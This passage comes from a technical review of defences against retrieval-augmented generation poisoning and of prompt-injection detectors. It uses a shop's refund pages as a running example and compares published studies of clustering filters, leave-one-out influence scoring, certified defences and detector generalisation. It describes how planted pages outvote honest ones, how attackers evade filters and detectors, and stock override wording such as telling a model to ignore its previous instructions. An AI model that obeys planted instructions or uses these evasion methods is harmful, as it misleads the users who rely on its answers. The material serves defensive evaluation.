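Most of the proposed defences compare the retrieved pages with one another, and the simplest comparison is a vote. Suppose an attacker has planted three pages that give 90 days. If the search retrieves five pages, the three false ones outvote the two honest ones. If it retrieves ten and the other seven are honest, the false pages lose. In general, if $b$ false pages and $h$ honest pages each state an answer, the false answer wins when

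$$b > h$$

Retrieving more pages helps only if the extra pages answer the question. The shop may have seven genuine pages that answer a common question about return periods. It may have only two that answer a rare one, such as whether a customer can return a kettle after a safety recall, and the rest of the search results will be about something else.

| Pages retrieved | False | Honest and relevant | Irrelevant | Winner |
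|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, common question | 3 | 2 | 0 | False answer |
| 10, common question | 3 | 7 | 0 | True answer |
| 10, rare question | 3 | 2 | 5 | False answer |

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, found this limit in practice. Their defence retrieves three times as many texts as usual and then filters them. Answers stayed accurate until the attacker planted more than seven texts per question, when accuracy began to fall. Most of the questions had no more than five relevant clean texts in the collection, so the defence had little clean evidence to retrieve. They argue that planting so many texts is impractical because operators would notice them. That is plausible for a shop's own pages but less so for the open web.

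However, a model given all the pages at once doesn't simply follow the majority. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested almost exactly the comparison above. Llama-2-13B gave the attacker's answer 76% of the time with three poisoned documents among five, and 74% with three among ten. The extra pages may have helped so little because many honest pages only mention the subject, whereas an attacker writes each false page to answer the question directly. GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer less often, 32% of the time with three among ten.

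Software takes a real vote among the pages only if it is built to do so. RobustRAG, an earlier defence, has the model answer from each page separately and then combines the answers. In tests by Cheng and colleagues with five poisoned texts per question, it gave the right answer 53% to 63% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 0% for an undefended system. Voting can't do much better when the attacker has planted enough pages to outvote the accurate ones.

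### Do false pages stand out or stick together?

A defence can try to remove false pages before the model reads them, but it needs some way to identify them. GuardRAG assumes that pages written to push the same false answer will be unusually similar to one another. Jiao and colleagues tested this on 900 questions under attack. In 896 of them, the poisoned documents were more similar to one another than to the clean ones.

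GuardRAG first retrieves ten documents instead of five and drops near-duplicates. It then groups the remaining documents by the distance between their embeddings, with a distance limit that it recalculates for each question. Each group $C$ gets a suspicion score:

$$S = \cos(q, \mu) \cdot \log(|C| + 1) \cdot \frac{1}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here $q$ is the embedding of the question, $\mu$ is the centre of the group, $|C|$ is the number of documents in it and $\sigma$ is their average distance from the centre. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A large, tight group that closely matches the question gets the highest score, and GuardRAG removes it. GuardRAG never removes a group of fewer than three documents.

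On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, attacks using five poisoned documents per question succeeded 77% of the time against Llama-2-13B. GuardRAG reduced that rate to 6% and raised the share of correct answers from 30% to 88%. Removing the suspicious group provided most of the protection, but accuracy also depended on the wider search. When GuardRAG searched only five documents, three of them poisoned, it stopped most attacks, but the model answered only 60% of questions correctly because little unpoisoned evidence remained.

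Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that GuardRAG weakens when few poisoned documents are present. If page B is the only false page, it can't form a group of three, and GuardRAG might remove three similar accurate pages and leave page B in place. The method also weakened when the attacker knew how it worked and chose less similar texts. Attacks then succeeded 23% of the time, and only 64% of answers were correct.

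Qazi and colleagues make almost the opposite assumption. They expect false sentences to be the odd ones out, because those sentences contradict the rest of the evidence. Their filter, GLAD, scores each retrieved sentence by its average similarity to the others:

$$\mathrm{coh}(e_i) = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\cos(v_i, v_j)$$

where $v_i$ is the embedding of sentence $e_i$ and $k$ is the number of sentences. GLAD combines this with a second score based on the words the sentences share, then keeps the ten least suspicious of 20 sentences. It removed 70% to 86% of the planted ones. Since it always discards half of the sentences, random removal would be expected to catch about 50%, so its real advantage is smaller than the headline rate suggests. The word-based score alone caught only 17% to 27%, which means that it removed mostly honest sentences.

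GLAD recovered 73% to 80% of the F1 lost on LIAR-RAW and made no clear difference when there was no attack. RAGDefender, an existing filter whose developers reported a detection rate of 94% on other attacks, caught only 27% to 38% of the planted sentences. In one RAWFC setting, the classifier did worse with RAGDefender than with no defence. But GLAD's test was also easy, because one model wrote all the false sentences and the attacker didn't know about the filter.

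The shop can't tell in advance which assumption to use. One false page among many honest ones is likely to be an outlier, while five written from the same prompt are likely to form a cluster. A filter designed for one case can remove the honest pages in the other.

Cheng and colleagues' defence, RAGuard, looks for unnatural writing instead. It measures how predictable a text $R$ is to a language model, using the average

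$$f(R) = -\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_i \log p(r_i \mid r_{0:i-1})$$

where $r_i$ is the $i$th word and $|R|$ is the number of words. Higher values mean less predictable text. RAGuard splits each text in half and flags it if the two halves differ unusually in predictability or if either half is unusually unpredictable. It also flags texts that match the question too closely, since attackers often build the question into the text to get it retrieved.

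Against PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, RAGuard missed 3.8% of poisoned texts and wrongly removed 2.8% of clean ones. The system answered 99.9% of the target questions correctly. When GPT-4 or human writers reworded the poisoned texts to sound natural, it still answered at least 97% correctly on all five datasets.

RAGuard limits how closely a page may match the question, and sets that limit using 1,000 texts sampled at random from the collection. Nearly any page that a search retrieves should match the question better than almost all random pages, so this rule should remove most genuine results too. That is hard to reconcile with the low false alarm rate. Even if the figures hold up, RAGuard would probably miss a version of page B that copies a genuine refund page and changes one number, because the copy would read as naturally as the original and match the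 question no more closely.

### Which page is controlling the answer?

Another way to find a false page is to measure how much it influences the answer, much as CausalArmor does for an agent's actions. *RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026) has two layers and works differently from Cheng and colleagues' defence of the same name. The first layer trains the search system on pairs of honest and poisoned documents, so that it learns to rank the poisoned ones lower. The second generates an answer from all the retrieved documents, then generates further answers, leaving out a different document each time.

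For each document $i$, the software calculates

$$A_i = (1 - s_i) + \lambda \max(0, \Delta H_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the similarity between the full answer and the answer without document $i$. $\Delta H_i$ measures how much more certain the model becomes when the document is gone, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that term. The software removes the document with the highest score and generates the final answer from the rest.

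With 10% of the data poisoned, the attack success rate on Natural Questions was 10.1%. Training the search system reduced it to 7.2%, and leaving out documents reduced it to zero. With 5% poisoned, however, attacks succeeded more often against the trained search system (9.1%) than against the ordinary one (6.1%).

The zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because Kumar and colleagues ran each condition only once, with between 33 and 190 questions open to attack and at most one poisoned document among those retrieved. They didn't test PoisonedRAG's texts, which attackers write to be retrieved and to mislead the model. The search system also found the right document in its top five for less than a third of questions, so the test is little evidence of how the method would perform in a pipeline with good retrieval. The method also needs six answers from the model for every five documents retrieved.

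Suppose the assistant answers "90 days" because of page B. Removing page B changes the answer to "30 days", which identifies page B as the source. If a second false page also gives 90 days, removing either one leaves the other to support the false answer, so the method identifies neither. Kumar and colleagues say the method's design prevents it from detecting this case. They propose removing pages one after another but haven't measured how well that works.

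Even with one false page, the change from "90 days" to "30 days" may be too small for an embedding comparison to detect. If only one page has the right answer, removing it changes the model's answer a great deal, so the defence may discard the page the customer most needs.

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, measure influence inside the model instead. As a model writes each token, it assigns attention weights to the earlier tokens, which control how much each one contributes. Their detector, D-SCAN, adds up the weights for each document, adjusts for the document's length and turns the results into shares $\hat{w}_k$ that sum to 1. It then calculates their entropy:

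$$H_{\text{doc}} = -\sum_k \hat{w}_k \log \hat{w}_k$$

Ren and colleagues found that poisoned documents tend to draw attention away from the rest, which lowers the entropy of the model's attention across documents. If five documents receive equal attention, the entropy is 1.61. If one receives 80% and the others 5% each, it falls to 0.78. They also found that the model was more confident in its answers after reading poisoned documents, so a developer can't rely on signs of uncertainty to reveal an attack.

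D-SCAN feeds the entropy and related measurements to a simple classifier. On three datasets, it scored an AUC of 0.83 to 0.93 with ten generated answers per question, and 0.80 to 0.88 with one. It also detected attacks that had failed to change the answer, which could help the shop find page B before a customer receives a wrong answer.

The D-SCAN tests used only texts generated by PoisonedRAG, with two false documents among five. All the questions needed evidence from several documents, so a model that was not under attack would spread its attention across them. The kettle question needs only one good page, and a model that concentrates on that page may look as if it is under attack. Like a probe, D-SCAN needs access to the model's internals.

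### What a mathematical guarantee covers

All of these filters rely on patterns found in experiments, which an attacker might avoid. In *PRA-RAG*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) instead try to prove a limit on the damage an attacker can do. Their method retrieves eight texts and forms all 56 possible sets of three. It represents each set by its embeddings and looks for the set at the centre of the smallest region that contains more than half of the sets. It then averages the embeddings of the three texts in that set, giving more weight to those that match the question, and passes the result to the model in place of the full search results.

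The proof requires that most of the sets contain no poisoned text. With $K$ retrieved texts, $\varepsilon$ of them poisoned, and sets of size $n$, the condition is

$$\binom{K - \varepsilon}{n} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{K}{n}$$

If one of the eight texts is poisoned, 35 of the 56 possible sets of three are clean and the condition holds. If two are poisoned, only 20 sets are clean and it fails. The condition is much stricter than a simple vote, in which three false texts among eight would still be outvoted.

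| Texts retrieved | Sets of three | Most poisoned texts the proof allows |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 56 | 1 |
| 12 | 220 | 2 |
| 16 | 560 | 3 |

The main tests used eight texts, 20% of them poisoned. That is 1.6 texts, so the guarantee would cover those tests if the researchers rounded down to one but not if they rounded up to two.

The guarantee also limits how far poisoned texts can move the final embedding, measured as an angle, but it doesn't cover the answer. In the tests under attack, the average limit ranged from 0.84 to 2.34 radians, or about 48 to 134 degrees. At 90 degrees, two embeddings have a cosine similarity of zero. The embeddings of a refund page that gives 30 days and a copy that gives 90 days are probably only a few degrees apart, so the answer could become false while the embedding stays well within the limit. To show that the chosen set is clean, Tan and colleagues also assume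 that clean and poisoned texts are far enough apart, which may not be true of page B.

PRA-RAG nonetheless did well in experiments. With Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, it reduced the attack success rate from 46% to 1% and raised accuracy from 26% to 62%, about the same as without an attack. On HotpotQA, the attack success rate fell from 48% to 3%, but accuracy reached only 37%, compared with 56% for RobustRAG.

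Cheng and colleagues also state a guarantee for their version of RAGuard. The guarantee assumes that poisoned texts appear in the search results no more often than in the collection as a whole. Attackers write their texts to be retrieved, so this assumption fails under the attacks RAGuard is meant to stop.

### When honest pages copy one another

Legitimate pages often share a source. Several of the shop's refund pages may repeat a paragraph from the official policy, and dozens of news sites may rewrite one agency report. Software that looks for suspicious agreement can wrongly flag such pages as a coordinated attack.

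Jiao and colleagues tested GuardRAG on this problem. With clean documents, 90% of its answers were correct. Adding near-identical copies of correct passages did not change accuracy, because GuardRAG removes duplicates before it looks for groups. When they added paraphrases instead, accuracy fell to 72%, and the filter removed more than a third of the clean documents. The paraphrases were different enough to avoid being removed as duplicates but similar enough to form a tight group.

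Copying also weakens a vote. Ten pages that repeat one report are no more reliable than the report, but a simple count treats them as ten independent sources. A mistake in the report then wins by ten votes, even without an attacker. The shop could count all pages with the same origin as one vote, but it would have to work out which pages those are, and paraphrasing hides the shared origin whether the writer is honest or an attacker.

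A recent change can also leave the correct answer in the minority. Suppose the shop extends its return period to 45 days but updates only one page. The other pages still give 30 days, so a majority vote rejects the only correct page, and a filter that looks for outliers may remove it. Telling the model to prefer newer information creates a different vulnerability. CorruptRAG, an existing attack that Tan and colleagues used to test PRA-RAG, presents the correct answer as outdated and a false one as the latest.

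### Who wrote the page?

The shop could use what it knows about where the pages came from, instead of inferring from the text which ones are false. Staff wrote some of the refund pages, and outsiders can edit others. If the assistant takes return periods only from the staff pages, page B never reaches the model, however many copies the attacker makes. This also solves the problem of rare questions, because one trustworthy page is enough.

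A digital signature makes a page's origin harder to fake. The author's software uses a secret key to compute a code from the page, and the pipeline uses a matching public key to check that the page came from that author and hasn't changed since. Changing 30 to 90 would invalidate the signature. But a signature doesn't show that a page is true. An employee can sign a page that contains a mistake, and an attacker who takes over an employee's account can sign page B.

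The pipeline has to take information about the source from its own records, because an attacker can imitate a page's appearance. The most damaging attack in Wang and colleagues' tests kept the style and apparent source of a real document. Their benchmark records the publisher, web address and publication date of each honest document, and links 11,313 pieces of evidence to 4,120 publishers and other sources. They offer these links for future research but don't test whether a system that uses them resists false content better. The case for relying on source identity is strong in principle, but none of these experiments measures how much it helps.

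Curated collections are another option, but not a complete defence. Qazi and colleagues took the evidence for their tests from the open web partly because encyclopedias have editorial controls. They also cite a 2024 study led by Nicholas Carlini, which found that an attacker could plant content in widely used datasets, including snapshots of Wikipedia, for under $60. Editors may correct a false statement within hours, but a pipeline that downloaded it before the correction will keep the false version until the next update.

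Restricting the sources also restricts what the assistant can answer. A shop can sign its own returns policy, but an assistant that answers questions about the news has to read pages from publishers its operator doesn't control. Records of who published each page could still improve the vote, since the software could count one vote per publisher instead of one per page. The attacker would then need pages from several publishers, although setting up a few more websites is not very expensive.

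## Do injection detectors work on text unlike their training data?

A prompt shield that helps protect an assistant answering from the open web has to recognise planted instructions in kinds of text it has never processed before. Developers' published scores are often a poor guide to how well it will do this. Meta's first Prompt Guard, for example, did much worse on a separate dataset than on text from its training sources.

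### Why a random split flatters a detector

Suppose the shop trains its own shield. It collects 5,000 planted instructions from a hacking competition and 5,000 harmless business emails, trains on a random 80% and tests on the rest. No test item appears in the training data, but in both sets every attack is a competition entry and every harmless item is an email. A classifier that learns to recognise greetings and signatures would score close to 100% without learning anything about planted instructions, and it would do little better than guessing on a refund page.

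Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found the same weakness in the public datasets that researchers use. The study combined 18 of them, about 105,000 prompts in total, and merged two that were nearly alike. Of the resulting 17, six contained only attacks and five only harmless text, so for those 11, knowing which dataset a prompt came from is enough to know whether it is an attack. Fomin then trained a classifier on a language model's activations to identify each prompt's dataset, and it was right 89% of the time.

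### Leaving out a whole dataset

The remedy is to keep one dataset out of training altogether and test on that. The researcher repeats this for each dataset in turn. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the full collection and $f_{\mathcal{D} \setminus D_i}$ is a detector trained on everything except dataset $D_i$, the score for that dataset is

$$\mathrm{LODO}_i = \mathrm{Metric}(f_{\mathcal{D} \setminus D_i}, D_i)$$

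Researchers in other areas of machine learning were already using leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) when Fomin applied it to probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's activations as input.

With Llama 3.1 8B as the underlying model, the probe's AUC was 0.996 on random splits and 0.912 when the test dataset was new. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so the share of pairs in which the harmless prompt scored higher rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Probes on three other models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, had AUCs above 0.99 on random splits and between 0.829 and 0.920 on new datasets.

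Accuracy fell far more on some datasets than on others. On the Enron collection of business emails, it fell from 99.2% to 82.6%. All of these emails are harmless, so every error is a false alarm, and the false alarm rate rose from under 1% to about 17%. On the SafeGuard dataset, accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. Results also depended on the underlying model. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks inside tool responses, the probe detected 98.9% of attacks with Llama 3.1 8B and none with Qwen 3.5 2B.

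Fomin tried seven standard ways of making a classifier ignore which dataset a prompt came from. The best improved the result by 0.7 points. One of the seven deleted the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset, and accuracy fell by 1.75 points, whereas deleting 16 random directions made almost no difference. This suggests that the classifier uses some of the same signals to recognise a dataset and to recognise an attack. The result doesn't prove that these shortcuts cause the whole drop, and Fomin doesn't claim that they do.

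Leaving out one dataset can still be too easy a test if a similar one remains in training, so Fomin also left out whole categories of attack. For directly harmful requests, accuracy fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, because the two datasets in that category resemble each other. For indirect injection, it fell only from 62.3% to 61.6%. Training on planted instructions from one source apparently did little to help the probe detect those from another.

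### Four kinds of detector on planted instructions

Fomin also tested released products on the same collection. The table shows the share of indirect injections each detector caught. Most of these injections were hidden in emails, tables or code.

| Detector | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 37.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 27.4% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as a judge | 7.1% | 4.4% |
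| Probe, threshold 0.5 | 66.7% | 6.8% |
| Probe, threshold 0.9 | 53.1% | 3.7% |

The probe was tested on datasets it had not trained on, but the products were tested as released and may have trained on some of this data. Llama Guard's low score is also unsurprising because Meta built it to detect harmful content, and it caught 97.4% of directly harmful requests.

The probe leads partly because it flags more text. When Fomin adjusted the probe's threshold to match Llama Guard's false alarm rate of 3.0%, it still caught 60.4% of the planted instructions. At Prompt Guard 2's rate of 0.4%, the probe caught 20.5% and Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3%. The paper's general claim that the probe leads at equal false alarm rates is therefore wrong for Prompt Guard 2, the only product in the table that Meta designed as a prompt shield.

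The judge's 7.1% reflects its instructions as much as the model. Fomin gave the same model four different instructions on a smaller set of 10,054 prompts.

| Instruction to the judge | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Classify as safe or unsafe | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Same, with indirect injection named | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Three worked examples added | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| "Security analyst" role | 93.0% | 18.9% |

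Naming the attack in the prompt doubled the detection rate and reduced false alarms, so a developer who tests a judge with one plain prompt may badly underestimate it. The security analyst prompt's 93% is much less useful than it looks, because with that prompt the judge also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions planted in emails, tables and code.

Two dedicated detectors, from the companies ProtectAI and Deepset, performed very differently even though both are versions of the same small encoder. ProtectAI's caught 8% of indirect injections with a false alarm rate of 4.2%, while Deepset's caught over 99.9% with a false alarm rate of 82.4%. On the shop's 1,050 refund pages, 50 of them poisoned, the ProtectAI detector would find 4 poisoned pages and wrongly flag 42 clean ones. The Deepset detector would find all 50 but also flag 824 clean ones, leaving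 the assistant only 176 pages to read if flagged pages were withheld.

### Fifteen detectors on an agent's tool outputs

Most of these datasets consist of prompts and documents written in ordinary prose, but an agent's shield mostly scans text such as database records, lists and short confirmations. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 detectors on that kind of text. The detectors range from small encoders released in 2023 to models released in 2026 for use with agents, and include PIGuard, Meta's Prompt Guard models and three ProtectAI models. Liu also tested two general-purpose models as judges and gave each the user's request.

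The texts came from two simulated environments. AgentDojo's 97 tasks cover office work, travel, banking and workplace chat. τ-bench simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline, which makes it the closer match to the shop. Both come with a correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without a language model or an attacker and recorded what the tools returned. All the outputs were therefore harmless, so any flag was a false alarm.

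For the attacks, Liu planted instructions in the environment and ran the same calls again. Any output that changed contained planted text. An earlier search for the attacks' exact wording had failed because AgentDojo splits long text across several lines. τ-bench has no built-in place for an attacker to write, so Liu used product names, which a marketplace seller could control.

The table shows false alarm rates at each detector's default threshold. It shows detection rates at a different threshold, chosen so that the detector flags 1% of the harmless text in that test. A task counts as stopped if the detector flags any of its harmless outputs. All figures are percentages.

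| Detector | AgentDojo false alarms | AgentDojo tasks stopped | AgentDojo detection | τ-bench false alarms | τ-bench detection | BIPIA detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JasperLS | 78.5 | 97.9 | 23.4 | 93.1 | 18.7 | 4.9 |
| ProtectAI v1 | 3.5 | 12.4 | 0.7 | 5.1 | 23.3 | 0.4 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1 | 69.1 | 0.5 | 66.9 | 10.1 | 0.7 |
| ProtectAI v2-small | 12.1 | 34.0 | 7.6 | 1.4 | 30.1 | 1.4 |
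| TestSavant-L | 3.2 | 10.3 | 27.8 | 1.8 | 24.5 | 16.3 |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9 | 53.6 | 9.5 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 36.0 |
| PIGuard | 29.5 | 59.8 | 2.1 | 11.0 | 52.7 | 95.1 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 60.9 | 0.0 | 60.8 | 31.7 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6 | 2.1 | 69.4 | 0.0 | 57.9 | 10.4 |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 0.9 | 3.1 | 61.1 | 0.0 | 21.9 | 4.6 |
| Sentinel v2 | 2.1 | 7.2 | 20.8 | 0.5 | 68.7 | 20.2 |
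| Sheltron | 10.6 | 28.9 | 20.1 | 4.4 | 95.2 | 57.2 |
| Prismor | 6.5 | 17.5 | 72.2 | 46.2 | 15.2 | 4.0 |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9 | 3.1 | 73.8 | 0.0 | 90.8 | 3.5 |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.2 | 0.7 | 100.0 | 37.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B as judge | – | – | 57.4 | 4.4 | 54.3 | 14.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | – | – | 55.3 | 5.4 | 78.3 | 8.3 |

ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs, although it flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails. A shop that had tried it on web pages would have had no warning. The damage to whole tasks is larger still, because each task needs about 3.5 tool outputs on average. If false alarms struck independently, the share of tasks stopped would be

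$$1 - (1 - 0.301)^{3.5} \approx 71\%$$

which is close to the 69.1% that Liu measured. The flagged outputs contained no instructions. One that PIGuard scored 1.00, the highest possible, was a message confirming that a password had changed.

Much of the problem comes from formatting. AgentDojo returns records as labelled fields, and when Liu removed the labels, PIGuard's false alarm rate on one set of outputs fell from 20.0% to 6.7% with almost no change in detection. Sheltron accepts a tag for the source of a text, and labelling τ-bench outputs as tool results instead of "other" cut its false alarm rate from 85.6% to 4.4%. Both fixes are easy, but they don't make a poor detector good. Even without the field labels, PIGuard caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo's attacks at a 1% false alarm rate.

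PIGuard's detection rate also depends heavily on its threshold. At the default setting, it caught 73.1% of AgentDojo's planted instructions but flagged a fifth of the harmless outputs. Raising the threshold until false alarms fell to 1% cut the detection rate to 2.1%.

A detector's false alarms on one agent benchmark were a good guide to its false alarms on the other. Its detection rate was not. Liu compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which takes every pair of detectors and counts whether two tests put them in the same order:

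$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Between the two agent benchmarks, it was 0.67 for false alarms and 0.28 for detection. Between BIPIA and AgentDojo, it was 0.01 for detection. Of the 105 possible pairs among the fifteen detectors, 53 were ranked in the same order on BIPIA and AgentDojo, so a BIPIA ranking was about as good as chance for choosing a detector for AgentDojo.

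### Finding the test in the training data

PIGuard is the best detector on BIPIA by a wide margin and one of the worst on AgentDojo. Its developers released its training data, so Liu could look there for an explanation. Liu searched the data for the first 80 characters of every BIPIA attack and the first 120 characters of every clean BIPIA text, ignoring differences in spacing and capital letters.

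PIGuard's training data contained 1,116 BIPIA inputs. BIPIA splits its attacks into a training half and a test half. The data included 65 of the 75 text attacks in the training half and 31% of the clean emails, but none of the test-half attacks, in keeping with usual practice. The 95.1% in the table uses only test-half attacks, and including the training-half attacks raises it to 97.9%. Memorised attacks add very little to the score, but both halves come from the same generator and appear in the same kinds of document, so the test is still easy for PIGuard.

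PIGuard was trained on 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but as short prompts rather than as text inside a tool's response. When Liu planted all 62 in τ-bench product names, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool outputs containing attacks from its training data and 55.8% of those containing new attacks. Only nine attacks were new, too few for the small difference to be meaningful, but there is no sign that training on the wording helped.

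Horizon-Labs' detector, which leads on both agent benchmarks, provides similar evidence. Liu searched the five public sources of planted instructions in its training set and found no attacks from AgentDojo, InjecAgent or BIPIA. Those sources do contain other instructions planted in documents and tool responses. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs whose form resembles its training inputs, even if it wasn't trained on the particular attack. The evidence is consistent with this, but it comes from the two detectors whose developers published enough to audit, and Liu's exact-match search would miss paraphrased attacks. The AgentDojo score of Wolf Defender, the runner-up on that benchmark, deserves more suspicion because its training data is private and its developers report results on a test built from AgentDojo's attacks.

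Detection also depends on how the attack is worded. AgentDojo's attacks are blunt orders to the model, such as telling it to ignore its previous instructions. Prompt Guard 2 is designed to detect such orders, and its larger version caught 69.4% of AgentDojo's attacks. The same version caught 10.4% on BIPIA, where the planted text often reads like an ordinary request. The polite line in page A is more like BIPIA's attacks.

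Nearly all the detectors missed most injections with certain goals. BIPIA includes instructions to do a harmless task unrelated to the user's, and no detector except PIGuard caught more than 39% of these. The Qwen judge caught 1% of the instructions to change how the assistant answers, for instance by writing the reply backwards. Liu used a prompt that asked about unrequested actions or tasks, and didn't try another wording. A shop worried about a planted instruction to quote 90 days to every customer would also need to ask its judge about instructions that change the assistant's answers.

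These detection rates are probably too high, because Liu set each threshold on the same harmless texts used to measure false alarms. A company using a detector has to choose its threshold in advance. The threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate on AgentDojo also depends on about six of 585 harmless outputs, so some figures are unstable. For example, the 95% interval for the Llama judge's 55.3% detection rate runs from 26.6% to 75.2%.

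### Misses that look like safe text

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set a threshold in advance for ProtectAI v2 and each of the two Prompt Guard 2 models, so that each model flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in a standard dataset. Biswas then tested the models at the same thresholds on other kinds of text, including jailbreaks and instructions planted in emails and tables. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%.

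Biswas also measured how sure the detectors were when they were wrong. If $p_i$ is the probability of an attack that the detector gives to text $i$, and $M$ is the set of attacks it missed, the severity is

$$S = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{i \in M} (1 - p_i)$$

In every case with enough missed attacks to measure, the detectors' typical confidence that a missed attack was harmless was between 0.99 and 1.00. A shop that blocked pages with high attack scores and sent doubtful ones to an employee would therefore still let most of these attacks through.

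Calibration error, a common check on a detector's confidence, can hide this failure. On one set of documents with planted scams and misinformation, a Prompt Guard 2 model had an overall calibration error of 0.06, which looks good, but its error on the attacks alone was 0.91. Only 60 of the 838 documents were attacks, so a program that gave every document a score of zero would have an overall error of just 0.07.

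Some of the instructions that the detectors missed would not have worked on a model, so Biswas tested the planted instructions on two small Qwen models with no other defence. The detectors had missed most of the instructions that the models obeyed.

### New subjects, disguised spelling and unfamiliar formats

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained three detectors on a shared set of prompts, then tested them separately on new subjects, altered spelling and new formats, which makes it easier to tell what breaks a detector. The strongest of the three, based on the DeBERTa encoder, reached an F1 of 0.988 on ordinary test data.

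DistilBERT, a smaller encoder, failed in two opposite ways when tested on specialist subjects. It caught at least 99% of attacks in medical, legal and financial language but only 43.5% in prompts about computer code. In legal language, it also flagged about a quarter of harmless texts, with large differences between training runs. Averaging the results over the four subjects would hide both problems.

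Altered spelling hurt detection much less. The researchers replaced letters with digits or lookalike characters, or inserted invisible ones, and their three detectors still caught 96.5% to 98.8% of attacks. However, the training data already contained the same kinds of disguise, which weakens this as evidence of robustness. Prompt Guard 2 caught only 32% of the disguised attacks, compared with 37% of the ordinary ones, so the disguise explains little of its poor result.

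Format mattered more, as it had in Liu's work. Shire and Kim took harmless prompts about security, which were already hard for the DeBERTa detector, and wrapped them in data fields, surrounded them with filler or put an official-looking instruction in front. The detector wrongly flagged 81% of these altered prompts, compared with 38% of the full set of unaltered security prompts.

They tried to reduce the false alarms by adding 419 harmless training examples. The false-alarm rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on test prompts written to similar guidelines, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on prompts about the same subjects from public conversation datasets. If they had tested only on their own prompts, the problem would have seemed solved. The benchmark consists of single English prompts, not retrieved pages, so its exact rates don't apply to the shop, but the added training examples failed to transfer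 in much the same way as PIGuard's.

Some detectors do hold up on unfamiliar documents. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes one trained on Enron emails to find instructions that wait for a trigger. Its AUC was at least 0.9996 on other collections, including Wikipedia and web text. The researchers cut every document to 100 words for that test and warn that longer texts need thresholds adjusted for length. *AlignSentinel* (2026) also reports good results on two benchmarks outside the training data for a detector that uses the model's attention. In both papers the developers tested their own detector, and neither detector was among Liu's 15.

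### How far does pattern matching get?

A list of suspicious phrases needs no training data, but it can match only the phrases its author thought to include. The simple matcher in PIDS-Bench caught 3.5% of ordinary attacks and flagged 22.9% of harmless prompts about security, which tend to mention the same words.

A longer list of patterns does better. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested the pattern rules from its author's open-source detector on 8,276 attacks from three benchmarks, and they caught 63%. The rules caught about 92% of explicit attempts to override instructions and about 99% of attempts to steal data, which often contain an account number or a web address. For subtler planted instructions with no telltale phrase, the paper reports a detection ceiling of 35% to 45%.

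The rates for subtle attacks ranged from 11.7% to 75.4%, averaging about 37%. They describe one developer's list, and another list could do better or worse, so "ceiling" is too strong a word. The reason for the weakness is more convincing than the number, because a planted line that reads like an ordinary request contains little that a phrase list can match. A rule about sending data to outside addresses might still catch Page A's line, but it could also flag honest pages that ask customers to email their order number. One of the three tests of these rules used just eight harmless prompts to look for false alarms.

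Munirathinam also built a detector that looks for a sudden change in writing style within a document. It scored an F1 of 1.0 on a synthetic test set made by its developer, in which the injected instructions were in capital letters. On 50 new business documents, 30 of which contained attacks phrased like the surrounding text, it caught none of the attacks.

### What can a fixed test show?

A fixed test is useful for ruling detectors out. If a shield misses half of a set of old, public attacks, the shop can tell that the shield is weak against that kind of text without trying cleverer attacks. Such a test can also measure false alarms well, since these don't depend on what an attacker does. The shop can apply Liu's method to its own order system by running a few hundred typical lookups, checking that nobody has tampered with the records, and counting the flags.

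Even then, a perfect result leaves some doubt. If a detector flags none of $n$ independent harmless items, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

at 95% confidence. Horizon-Labs' detector stopped none of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3% on tasks of that kind. It says nothing definite about web pages or long contracts. Both agent benchmarks use tidy, invented records, and Liu expects real tool outputs to be messier.

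The shop also needs some test material unlike anything in the shield's training data, which is hard to ensure because most vendors don't publish that data. Writing new examples helps, as long as the person who writes them didn't also write the training examples. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses separate test sets for ordinary harmless prompts and for harmless prompts that resemble attacks, so good results on the ordinary prompts don't hide false alarms on the others.

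A high detection rate on a fixed test is harder to interpret than a low one. AgentDojo, τ-bench and BIPIA use the same attacks against every detector, and nobody rewrites the ones that fail. Liu therefore treats the detection rates, including Horizon-Labs' 100% on τ-bench, as upper limits on what the detectors would achieve against an attacker trying to evade them.

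## What do false alarms and delays cost?

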